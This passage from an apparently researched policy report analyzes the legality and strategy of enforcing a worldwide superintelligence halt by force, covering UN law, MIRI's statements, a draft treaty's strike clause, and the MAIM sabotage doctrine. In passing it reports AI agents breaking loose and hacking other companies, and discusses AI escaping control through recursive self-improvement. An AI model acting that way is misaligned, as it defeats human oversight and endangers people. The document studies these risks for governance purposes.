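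### Authorization by the Security Council

The coalition's best legal route is through the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can authorize force once it finds a "threat to the peace," without waiting for an attack or for proof that anyone intends one. Authorization requires votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If those five and four other members feared superintelligence as Yudkowsky does, they could lawfully authorize a strike on the site in the example.

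The Security Council could impose the halt itself. In 2004 it ordered all UN members, including those that had never signed the treaties on weapons of mass destruction, to adopt laws to keep such weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI would bind a country that had refused to join the halt, because UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Force would still need separate authorization, but the coalition would then be enforcing a legal obligation that applied to the host country.

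The veto could block Security Council authorization in the cases that matter most, because the companies most likely to build a superintelligence are in the United States and China, both permanent members. Either could veto action against itself, and probably would veto action against an ally whose data center served its own companies. In Yudkowsky's example of a Russian data center, Russia could veto the resolution, because the Charter does not require a permanent member to abstain from a vote on using force against it.

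A coalition blocked by a veto in the UN Security Council could turn to the General Assembly. The 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution allows the Assembly to recommend collective measures, including force, when a veto has deadlocked the Council. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), which condemns the attack on Iran, finds it plausible that the Assembly could support force under this resolution. Some lawyers doubt that a recommendation can make an otherwise illegal attack lawful. But a recommendation would at least require two-thirds of the states voting to agree that the danger was real, which is a much better check than the coalition's own opinion.

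### Consent by treaty

A country can consent to a foreign strike on its territory, and it might do so in advance by treaty. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state in grave circumstances such as genocide. If a country that joined the halt had accepted a similar clause and then cheated, the other members could argue that it had consented to the strike. It would probably reply that it had withdrawn its consent, and lawyers disagree about whether earlier consent can override a government's present objection.

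None of this applies to the country in the example, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The coalition's members cannot authorize one another to attack an outsider, however many members there are. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter also prevail over those under any other treaty, so a clause requiring members to bomb a non-party would not excuse them from the Charter's ban on force.

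A treaty rule can bind states that never joined the treaty if it becomes customary law. If almost every state treated the training of superintelligence as illegal for decades, a state that objected only after the rule had formed might be bound by it. Its training run would then be unlawful, but that would not authorize an airstrike. States often break international obligations, and the normal remedies are protests, sanctions and lawsuits.

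A government that joined the halt because it feared airstrikes could later argue that the treaty was void. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if an unlawful threat of force brought it about. Export controls and sanctions are legally safer ways to press a country to sign, because most lawyers do not regard economic pressure as force.

### The argument for a wider rule and the reply to it

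The coalition's best legal argument starts from the premise that states gave up the right to make war on the understanding that they could still protect themselves. If the coalition is right about the AI, nobody will be able to respond by the time an attack comes, and a veto may prevent the Security Council from acting before then. The ICJ left a little room for this argument in 1996, when it said it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake.

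In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany connect that opinion to an older "right of self-preservation," which most lawyers thought the Charter had abolished. They suggest that states facing threats to their existence may be reviving it because the Security Council does not protect them. They also consider the phrase "illegal but legitimate," which commentators used about NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, a war many governments supported although it had no clear legal basis. They think both ideas are open to abuse and would rather institutions dealt with such threats before they become existential.

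*Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply by lawyers, argues that a looser rule would bring back war as an ordinary tool of policy. Only a few governments can project force across the world, so only they would gain much from the change, and everyone else would lose some protection. The Statesman notes that a UN panel gave a similar warning when it rejected preventive self-defense in 2004, arguing that allowing one state to act this way would mean allowing all of them. Russia could then claim the same right against Ukraine, or China against Taiwan, and a government frightened of American AI could bomb data centers in Tennessee.

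This reply argues convincingly against letting each government judge for itself. It is less decisive against a narrow exception that required a very large group of states to agree and applied to their own data centers too. The replying lawyers complained that the United States and Israel had sought no vote at the UN and had proposed no rule that they would accept if others used it against them. An AI coalition could do both. Gill accepts that some unlawful uses of force, including NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, have escaped condemnation. In such cases, Gill says, negotiation must be virtually hopeless and the force must be no greater than the emergency requires. A single raid on an evacuated data center might qualify, but it would still be illegal, and the coalition would be asking other states to overlook that.

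If the strike were illegal, the host country in the example would have the right to defend itself, within the limits of necessity and proportionality. Milanovic says Iran had this right after the 2026 attack. The host country's allies could lawfully help it, and the coalition could not claim self-defense against a proportionate response because it had started the fighting illegally. Any leader who ordered the strike might also be guilty of the crime of aggression, although the International Criminal Court could not try American leaders for it because the United States has not joined the court.

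### Evidence that would change the analysis

The law sets no probability at which a danger justifies force, and a better estimate of extinction risk would not make a training run an attack. But if the coalition had evidence of hostile intent, such as intercepted orders to use the AI to disable other countries' air defenses, it could make a fairly ordinary claim of anticipatory self-defense. Gill would want persuasive evidence that the government could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it had taken concrete steps to prepare one, and that only force would stop it.

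The coalition would also have a stronger claim if an AI at the site had already begun to do serious harm abroad, for instance by wrecking power plants or causing deaths, and the host government could not or would not stop it. The coalition could then point to an actual attack and a target connected to it. The United States and some of its allies accept that a state may use force in another country that is unwilling or unable to stop attacks from its territory, but many other governments reject this doctrine.

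Technical evidence would matter most at the Security Council. If researchers in many countries, including the host, could repeat an experiment showing that systems of this kind escape human control, the results could persuade the Council that there was a threat to the peace, even though they would not prove intent. They would also make a veto harder for a permanent member to defend. A record of serious offers that the host had refused, such as free medical AI or inspections by neutral experts, would help show that force was necessary.

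The coalition would be much more likely to have satellite pictures, records of chip purchases and estimates of the site's electricity use. A claim of self-defense based on this evidence would face the objection the United States made in 1981, that a dangerous capacity is not an attack.

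## How proponents restated the demand from 2024 to 2026

In its 2024 strategy documents, MIRI called for an enforced halt without mentioning airstrikes. Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the use of force in their September 2025 book, in milder language than the TIME article, and Yudkowsky described it explicitly again in April 2026. By then, the proposed coalition centered on the United States and China together, and the country it would threaten was North Korea instead of Russia.

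### 2024: an agreement with "actual teeth"

Malo Bourgon, who had just become MIRI's chief executive, published the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* in January 2024. After years of work on the technical problem of alignment, MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve it in time, so it would put policy and communications first. It wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them from malicious or careless users.

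In the update, Bourgon dealt with enforcement in a couple of sentences. He described the policy in the TIME article as an indefinite worldwide moratorium, enforced by "an international agreement with actual teeth," but did not explain how it would be enforced. He pointed readers to the reposted version with Yudkowsky's addenda, which included the airstrike proposal, so MIRI had not disowned it.

As a fallback, Bourgon also proposed that governments build an "off switch," the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to. Much of this is ordinary domestic regulation, which a government could start on without threatening anyone. He acknowledged that MIRI had until recently put more hope in a technical solution because a worldwide halt would so obviously be hard to enforce. He still thought policy work "very unlikely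 to save us," but he thought every other plan he knew of looked worse.

In May 2024, MIRI's communications manager set out the institute's strategy for persuading people. It held that policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death, including their own children's. Several people had advised a more diplomatic tone, but the manager rejected this, arguing that only "the full unvarnished message" would move governments to do something so drastic. Yet the strategy leaves out military force, which is surely the bluntest part of the message. The omission is understandable in a plan for reaching people who have never heard the basic argument, but they would have to go back to the TIME article to learn what happens to a country that refuses.

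MIRI continued to describe the danger bluntly. MIRI (2024) wrote in December that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments together suspended frontier AI research. In *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025, MIRI said that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert the catastrophe. That phrase could cover measures ranging from licensing to war.

### The book and its website

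Yudkowsky and Soares are more specific on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want monitoring first, along with measures that make evasion difficult and costly. If a state remains determined to proceed despite international pressure, they write that military force by the signatories "may be required," though they call this "not ideal." They intend the action to be limited, but they would accept a war if the other country chose to escalate.

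"May be required" is much softer than the TIME article's "be willing to destroy," though the policy is largely the same. The nuclear language has changed more. In 2023 Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. In the website's answer, he and Soares mention nuclear war only as a disaster that governments have so far avoided, and they don't discuss what would happen if the target country had nuclear weapons. They also describe escalation as the target's choice, but the coalition would have struck first, and if its strike was unlawful, the target would have a legal right to respond proportionately.

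Their example coalition is the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. All six would have to believe that their survival depended on nobody building a superintelligence. In Yudkowsky's 2023 example, Russia was the holdout. Including it in the coalition removes the most dangerous target but leaves unexplained what the other five would do if Russia stayed out.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that "this method has worked before." They point to eighty years without a large nuclear war, and to the "limited strike" on Iran in June 2025. The strike is a poor precedent for the coalition they propose, because the United States and Israel acted on their own judgment, and China and Russia, two of the six powers on the list, questioned or denied that it was legal. Eight months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. India, Pakistan and Israel, which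 never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all built nuclear weapons, and no alliance of great powers bombed them for doing so.

The wider nuclear record is better evidence that governments can slow the spread of a technology. Yudkowsky and Soares think another eighty years might be long enough for AI too. But nine countries acquired nuclear weapons after the United States did, and humanity has survived. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it would not survive even one superintelligence, so an AI halt with the same record would have failed by that standard.

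### North Korea as the holdout

Yudkowsky gave the fullest restatement in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he published in April 2026 after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He describes a treaty under which governments would gather the world's specialized AI chips into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision. He then imagines that North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a data center that nobody can monitor. He argues that diplomats should tell North Korea, "You are terrifying the United States and China," and warn that conventional weapons will destroy the data center unless it shuts down.

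If the warning failed, the coalition would carry out the strike. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for the country and its leaders probably know this. But his support for the strike does not depend on that guess, because he thinks it would be insane to let fear of another country's first use of nuclear weapons wreck an arrangement that protects all life on Earth. He again rules out the coalition's use of nuclear weapons.

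North Korea is an easier case than Russia, which has thousands of warheads. A war with North Korea could still kill millions of people, but would be much less likely to cause a worldwide famine. With China in the coalition, North Korea would also have lost its most important ally. Yudkowsky does not consider a reply short of nuclear war. In 1994, when North Korea had not yet tested a bomb, the United States held back from striking Yongbyon largely because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. It still can, and South Koreans would suffer much of the harm from a decision that he assigns to Washington and Beijing.

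In 2023 Yudkowsky mostly insisted that lawful force differs from violence. In the essay he also explains the difference he values, which is that people can learn the rules and stay out of trouble, so that lawful force is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." He grants that predictable force can still be unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of the harvest. One commenter agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states reliably provide it, since many governments make exceptions to their own rules. This objection is particularly strong between countries, because a holdout could not learn much from a rule that the coalition enforced only against its enemies, as governments have done with nuclear programs.

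A predictable rule also needs a fixed trigger, and proponents' wording of it still varies. On the book's website, the coalition reacts to "any attempts to build a superintelligence," while in the North Korea example it reacts to an unmonitored data center, whatever its computers are doing. The data center trigger is easier to verify and closer to what Yudkowsky said in his 2023 TED talk, but it would also cover a government that was hiding an ordinary military computing center.

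He defends plain warnings with two historical examples. On one view, he writes, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's messages himself and mistook diplomatic courtesy for weakness. Saddam Hussein is thought to have misread the Americans in a similar way before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. But by January 1991 Saddam faced an explicit UN deadline and a huge army, and he still stayed in Kuwait.

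Other advocates of a ban leave force out of their proposals. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement (*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, 2026). If anyone outside the agreement tried to develop superintelligence, its members could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Those measures might well be enough against a country that still needed to buy chips, but they would do little about one that already had them, and Miotti names no further step. Yudkowsky says he mentioned airstrikes partly because critics would otherwise claim he hadn't noticed that someone might have to enforce the treaty.

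| Statement | Who would use force | Against whom | Steps before force | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME article, March 2023 | Governments in the agreement | A country outside it that builds a GPU cluster | None specified | Accept some risk of a nuclear exchange |
| *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, January 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not discussed |
| Website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Signatories | A state determined to press ahead | Monitoring, warnings, international pressure | Accept war if the target escalates |
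| *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, April 2026 | The great powers in the treaty | North Korea, with an unmonitored data center | Diplomacy and an explicit warning | Nuclear retaliation unlikely, and no reason to hold back |
| Miotti, June 2026 | Nobody | Does not apply | Export controls, sanctions, intelligence cooperation | Not discussed |

In November 2025, MIRI's policy team also published a draft treaty with an article on the use of force.

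### Doubts that a treaty could do this

In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a reviewer who knew Yudkowsky's circle from its edges and had not thought much about AI risk thought the book asked for too little. The reviewer compared its call for a treaty to warning that drug cartels are about to fight a war on your street, then asking the homeowners' association for a stern resolution. When a commenter asked for a better plan, the reviewer admitted to having none. The reviewer said that measures on the scale of the threat would be something like a world government, or shutting everyone who knows how to build AI away from technology, hunting down those who refused, and accepting a nuclear war with China if necessary. The reviewer doubted that these would work either, and suspected that any real solution would have to make AI development unprofitable.

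A defender of the book replied that its minimum policy was much more limited, with a few great powers agreeing that anyone who builds a data center they can't monitor "gets hit with a bunker-buster." Another reader pointed out that nuclear restraint never depended on treaties alone. It also took sanctions, sabotaged centrifuges, quiet pressure on scientists, and leaders who knew that a mistake could end their civilization.

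These replies answer the homeowners' association objection, since Yudkowsky and Soares plainly want more than a resolution. They are weaker on China. A coalition led by the United States and China can threaten North Korea, but neither leader can easily threaten the other, and they have the two most advanced AI industries. One skeptic predicted that both would sign the treaty and build hidden clusters. The reply was that each country's intelligence services would probably find the other's clusters. That is plausible for the largest sites, but the other side would still have to decide what to do about a cluster it found in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

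Another common objection is that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky answers in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people said the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, and that governments then slowed their spread for decades without making anyone obey the IAEA in daily life. A ban on smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips would change nothing for most people. This argument is convincing as long as dangerous training needs that many chips. If better algorithms reduce the cost to what a small company can afford, inspectors would have to check far more places.

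### Would a leader who understood the danger build it?

The softer tone of the later statements depends on an argument about leaders' motives. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody is close to being able to make a superintelligence do what its operators want, so a leader who built one would die along with everyone else. They argue that leaders take risks and start wars but seldom seek their own destruction, so one who understood the danger would want to sign the treaty and help enforce it. In their view, force would be necessary only against leaders who did not understand, and most of those would back down when faced with a united group of great powers.

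The authors acknowledge that a leader may see building AI as a gamble rather than suicide. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to try it if AI had a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they don't think these are the odds. However, 5 percent is also the median AI researcher's estimate, so a president who consulted typical experts instead of MIRI would hear roughly the odds that the authors think might tempt a reckless state.

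The more a leader values success, the more tempting the gamble is. If the value of success is G and the loss from extinction is L, then with a 95 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of extinction, building looks worthwhile when 0.95 × G is greater than 0.05 × L, or when G is more than a nineteenth of L. At even odds, G has to exceed L, and if extinction is 95 percent likely, G has to be more than 19 times L. Quite a few rulers might build at the first odds, but hardly anyone would at the last.

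Rivalry makes this worse. Suppose a leader puts the danger at 20 percent, would prefer that nobody built the AI, and is sure that a rival will build an equally dangerous one. If the leader stays out, the 20 percent risk remains and the rival gets the benefits if the AI turns out to be safe. A leader who puts the danger at 95 percent has almost no benefits to lose and no reason to race. So a country whose leader understands that AI might kill everyone could still join the race. To stay out, the leader has to be nearly certain of it, as Yudkowsky is, or trust that the halt will hold against everyone else.

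Recognizing the danger has not stopped some people from building AI. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have both estimated the danger at around 20 percent, and both lead companies that train frontier models. Yudkowsky argues that the industry selects for people who cannot see the difficulties, and that Musk would not be running an AI company if anyone could talk him out of his optimism. Heads of government are selected differently, though it is not obvious that politics selects against overconfidence.

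Events in 2026 gave leaders more evidence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) cited AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. They also wrote that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos. Such incidents support the claim that developers do not fully control what they make. They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because an optimist can attribute them to faults that the next version will fix.

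Proponents' warnings about powerful AI can also make governments want it. Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A government might conclude from this that nobody should build a stronger model, or that it should own the strongest one itself. The Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models before their release and used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and its public version, Fable 5.

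## The draft treaty that authorizes military action

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an example treaty for a halt backed by force. It has fifteen articles and developed from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would create an Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, that decides by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would track chips and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that negotiators would revise.

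### The limits

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine its code and data first. Smaller runs would need no permission. A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because developers have released many of them publicly and nobody can recall them. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Members would have 120 days to find their chips and move them to such facilities.

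These limits would ban training runs as large as some that companies have already completed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three other detailed proposals, whose bans start higher, at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because nobody knows how large a run would be dangerous and because algorithms keep improving.

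The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A larger hidden site would be much faster. The times below again assume that chips run at half their peak speed and lose no time exchanging results. The last column summarizes Koopmanschap and Barten's findings.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Chance of detection from outside |
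|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 days | 32 years | Very low: fits in a 12-meter container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Low: has the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | High, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | High, and difficult to hide |

A site could therefore be 60 times over the chip limit and still look like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced may be unaccounted for. But a training run slightly over 10^24 FLOP would probably not be a catastrophe, since many models of that size already exist and haven't caused one. The margin between the limit and a dangerous run gives the coalition time to respond, but it also means that the first breach the coalition could prove might be far too small to justify bombing.

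The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell whether an unfinished model will be able to do that, so under Article II the coalition will presume that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An undeclared group of chips does not trigger this presumption by itself.

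If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the CTB could also tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, subject to a veto by either Council member. That would help if someone discovered a much more efficient training method, but it could also put a laboratory in breach without the laboratory having done anything new.

### From a suspicion to a finding

Suppose Brazil has joined the treaty, and American satellites photograph new cooling equipment behind an undeclared building near São Paulo. The United States and China would each verify compliance separately, and the CTB would have to give both of them everything it learned. A technician at the site might also report the building through a confidential channel, since members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

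Under Article XI, the United States would notify Brazil, the Council and the head of the CTB of its concern. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, but they think even five may be too long for AI.

If the explanation did not satisfy the Americans, they could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the Council approved, Brazil would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, though these searches would not stop anyone from sending a model out over the internet. Brazil and the United States would both have to accept the inspectors. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

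If the Americans waited for Brazil's answer and the Council approved the inspection immediately, inspectors would enter on the sixth day. By then, a site with 1,000 chips could be halfway through a forbidden run. The Council may order an inspection sooner, without waiting for an explanation, but it has no deadline to act. If it found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make Brazil give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

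This procedure seems workable for Brazil, but much less so for the two countries with the most chips. The Council needs consensus to approve an inspection or find a violation, and no rule excludes a member from decisions about itself. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The two powers might not join without a veto. The veto matters less at declared sites, where monitoring would be continuous, than at hidden ones, where each power would have to rely on its own spies.

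### What Article XII permits

Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips or intercepting them in transit, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. They also include disabling other facilities that directly enable AI development, which might extend to a chip factory or an electrical substation.

Any member may take these actions, against another member or a non-party, if there is "credible evidence" of activities aimed at developing superintelligence. The Council may recommend an attack, but members don't need its permission and are not required to attack. According to MIRI's summary, members need not enforce the ban on outsiders and must only help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to do so. Abecassis, one of the draft's co-authors, calls a "defensive military coalition" a key frame for the agreement. But a defensive alliance such as NATO obliges its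 members to help one that comes under attack, while each member of this coalition could wait for another to act.

Under Article XII, Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort. Members should first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. A member may not use an attack as a pretext to seize territory or resources or to overthrow a government, and it must stop once the threat is gone. It must also minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements." That is a loose standard, although the laws of war would still apply.

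When the action begins, or as soon afterwards as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The attacker must also commit to stopping once those conditions are met. Article XII does not require the explicit advance warning that Yudkowsky wants. A member under suspicion would usually have heard of the concern under Article XI, but a non-party might learn of it only when the attack began.

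After a Protective Action, the Council would review whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it failed any of these tests, the Council could order the same remedies as for any other violation. Members would also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions.

### Why the authors made force explicit

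Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave this kind of enforcement implicit. They spelled it out because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and think it works better when everyone knows what will happen. They also want force available against leaders who do not believe in the danger. Making enforcement explicit let them add limits against misuse.

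According to MIRI's summary, the draft is meant to prevent wars. MIRI argues that governments that grasp the danger may attack AI projects with or without a treaty's permission, and the draft offers them inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly way to withdraw from the treaty. This argument is reasonable if those governments would have attacked anyway. Others might have hesitated, and Article XII would give them a legal argument for attacking and a promise that fellow members would not punish them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such clause, so governments that bombed nuclear sites had no such promise from its members.

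The precedents do not show which effect would be stronger. Three months before the draft came out, Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) described destroying AI infrastructure as a last resort and cited Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. The draft adds the UN Security Council's power to authorize force and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with UN weapons inspections. One or two governments decided on each of the attacks on Iran and Iraq, without other states' advance consent. States did consent in advance to the Security Council's power, but the Council has to vote on each use of force. None of these precedents combined advance consent with a decision by a single government, as Article XII would.

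Other parts of the agreement would make an attack easier. Members would have to register the location, type and number of chips in every group above the limit, and update the register every 90 days. Inspectors need this information, but it would also help anyone planning an airstrike. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips into known places, where they are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. A government that distrusted the United States or China might see this as a reason not to join.

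### When one member acts alone

Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but they concede no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The emergency exception weakens the incentive to wait. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed the training limit a hundredfold in 12 days, so an attacker could plausibly argue that sanctions would take too long. The exception would therefore cover many of the most serious cases.

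A member might abuse this freedom against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without formally joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppose China announced that it had credible evidence of a hidden cluster on the island and began stopping ships to seize AI chips. Article XII allows this if the evidence is sound. If the United States thought China had invented the evidence, it could complain under Article XI, which covers misuse of Protective Actions, but the Council could not rule against China without China's vote.

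The United States would then argue that its promise not to retaliate did not apply, because the promise covers only actions that meet Article XII's requirements. The two powers would be in much the same position as if the article did not exist, except that China would have a treaty to cite. The United States could likewise veto a finding against one of its own strikes. Review would work better for an attack by a smaller member with no protector on the Council. The draft could let the other members judge strikes by the United States and China, but the two powers might then refuse to join.

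### Self-defense and states outside the agreement

Article XII cites self-defense under the UN Charter as the basis for the right to act, and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions." Most governments would require at least an imminent attack before using force in self-defense, but Article XII requires only that a state "imminently intends" to start developing superintelligence. An attack would still be far off, since the state would first have to succeed and the AI would then have to turn on people. The article therefore authorizes preventive force, though it uses the word "pre-emptive."

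Against a member, the coalition could also argue that the state consented in advance, and under the presumption in Article II it would not have to prove what the member's government was trying to build. Article XII covers non-parties that develop superintelligence "in violation of" the training and chip rules, although non-parties never agreed to those rules and are not bound by them. The legal case is therefore strongest against states that the coalition can already inspect and weakest against a holdout like North Korea.

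In a separate post about countries that don't join the treaty, MIRI's technical governance team relies much more on restricting chips than on military force. Members would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from these countries and ban imports of their AI services. Countries that joined would get technical help and supervised access to the coalition's computers. Nonmembers' existing chips would gradually wear out and become obsolete.

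The team also acknowledges that outsiders could break up the coalition. Members with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were not certain that someone could stop a forbidden project. Article XII therefore has to reassure frightened members as well as deter outsiders, but it offers little reassurance because it permits military action without requiring anyone to take it.

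### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a member may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording borrowed from earlier arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, give up or permanently disable all its chip clusters above the limit and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other members may still attack it if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

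Without such a rule, a country could join, build up a chip industry with the coalition's approval, and then leave and race ahead. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A treaty can provide that some duties outlast membership, which would give the coalition a better legal argument against a former member than against a country that never joined. The former member could still argue that it had withdrawn its consent.

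A much shorter notice period for withdrawal may be better. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for a similar agreement. Finke reasons that if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about four months. Finke assumes that members have no reliable way to stop the outsider, whereas Scher and colleagues expect them to stop it, by force if necessary. Anyone who doubts that Article XII would work therefore has a reason to want a shorter notice period.

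The exit rules could also discourage countries from joining, because a country that joined and later withdrew would lose chips it could have kept by staying out. Finke warns that a member is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. For the United States, leaving would mean giving up every large AI data center in the country, including Colossus 2, which has nearly 70,000 times the permitted capacity. Forcing it to do so would risk a war between nuclear powers.

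Scher and colleagues mention some ways to hold the United States and China to the agreement that would be less violent and safer than an airstrike on either country's soil. The two countries could install kill switches in each other's data centers, use chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licenses, or put important sites in third countries that could confiscate them. The draft does not require these measures, and Scher and colleagues think secure controls on the chips themselves may need another two to five years of development.

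### Political will

The paper concedes that no government is about to sign this agreement. It says that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. In his talk, Scher named political will first among the things still missing. He also feared that both countries might hide some chips before inspectors arrived and set up secret projects.

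MIRI replies in its summary that political will can emerge suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. That is possible, though a crisis could also speed up the race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even under the agreement, leaders might fear a covert project enough to consider scrapping the deal and building superintelligence themselves.

They therefore outline a gradual route. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs would come next, followed by negotiations over binding limits. The full agreement, including Article XII, would take effect only in the fourth stage. The first two stages would be useful even to governments that never intended to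 accept the rest.

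## Plans to sabotage or strike a rival's AI project, 2025–2026

The draft treaty would stop American and Chinese AI projects along with everyone else's. In 2025 and 2026, several writers on national security considered similar attacks on data centers to keep a rival from getting too far ahead, but did not call for a worldwide halt. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

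### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a superpower that started a nuclear war could expect the other to destroy it.

Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans lose control of it, the AI may kill or overpower everyone, including the Chinese. If they keep control, they could develop weapons that China cannot resist, and perhaps defenses that make its nuclear missiles useless. Either outcome threatens China's survival, and an American promise to use the AI peacefully would not help much, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. China therefore has a strong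 reason to stop the project while it still can, and the United States would have the same reason if China were ahead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the proposal, argues that Russia, whose own AI program is weak, might even prefer to start a war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leaders' models.

*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems take over the whole job of designing better AI systems. Thousands of AI systems doing this research, far faster than people and with little supervision, might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could ever close. They might also produce an AI system that nobody could control.

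Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default and expect states to behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. They also think governments should accept the arrangement and make it more stable. They reject a voluntary moratorium, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not agree to stop unless they could detect and prevent violations. They also reject an American attempt to monopolize superintelligence, which they expect other states to sabotage.

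### The steps from spying to bombing

The proposal has an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe attacks:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival's project to find out what it is doing and where.
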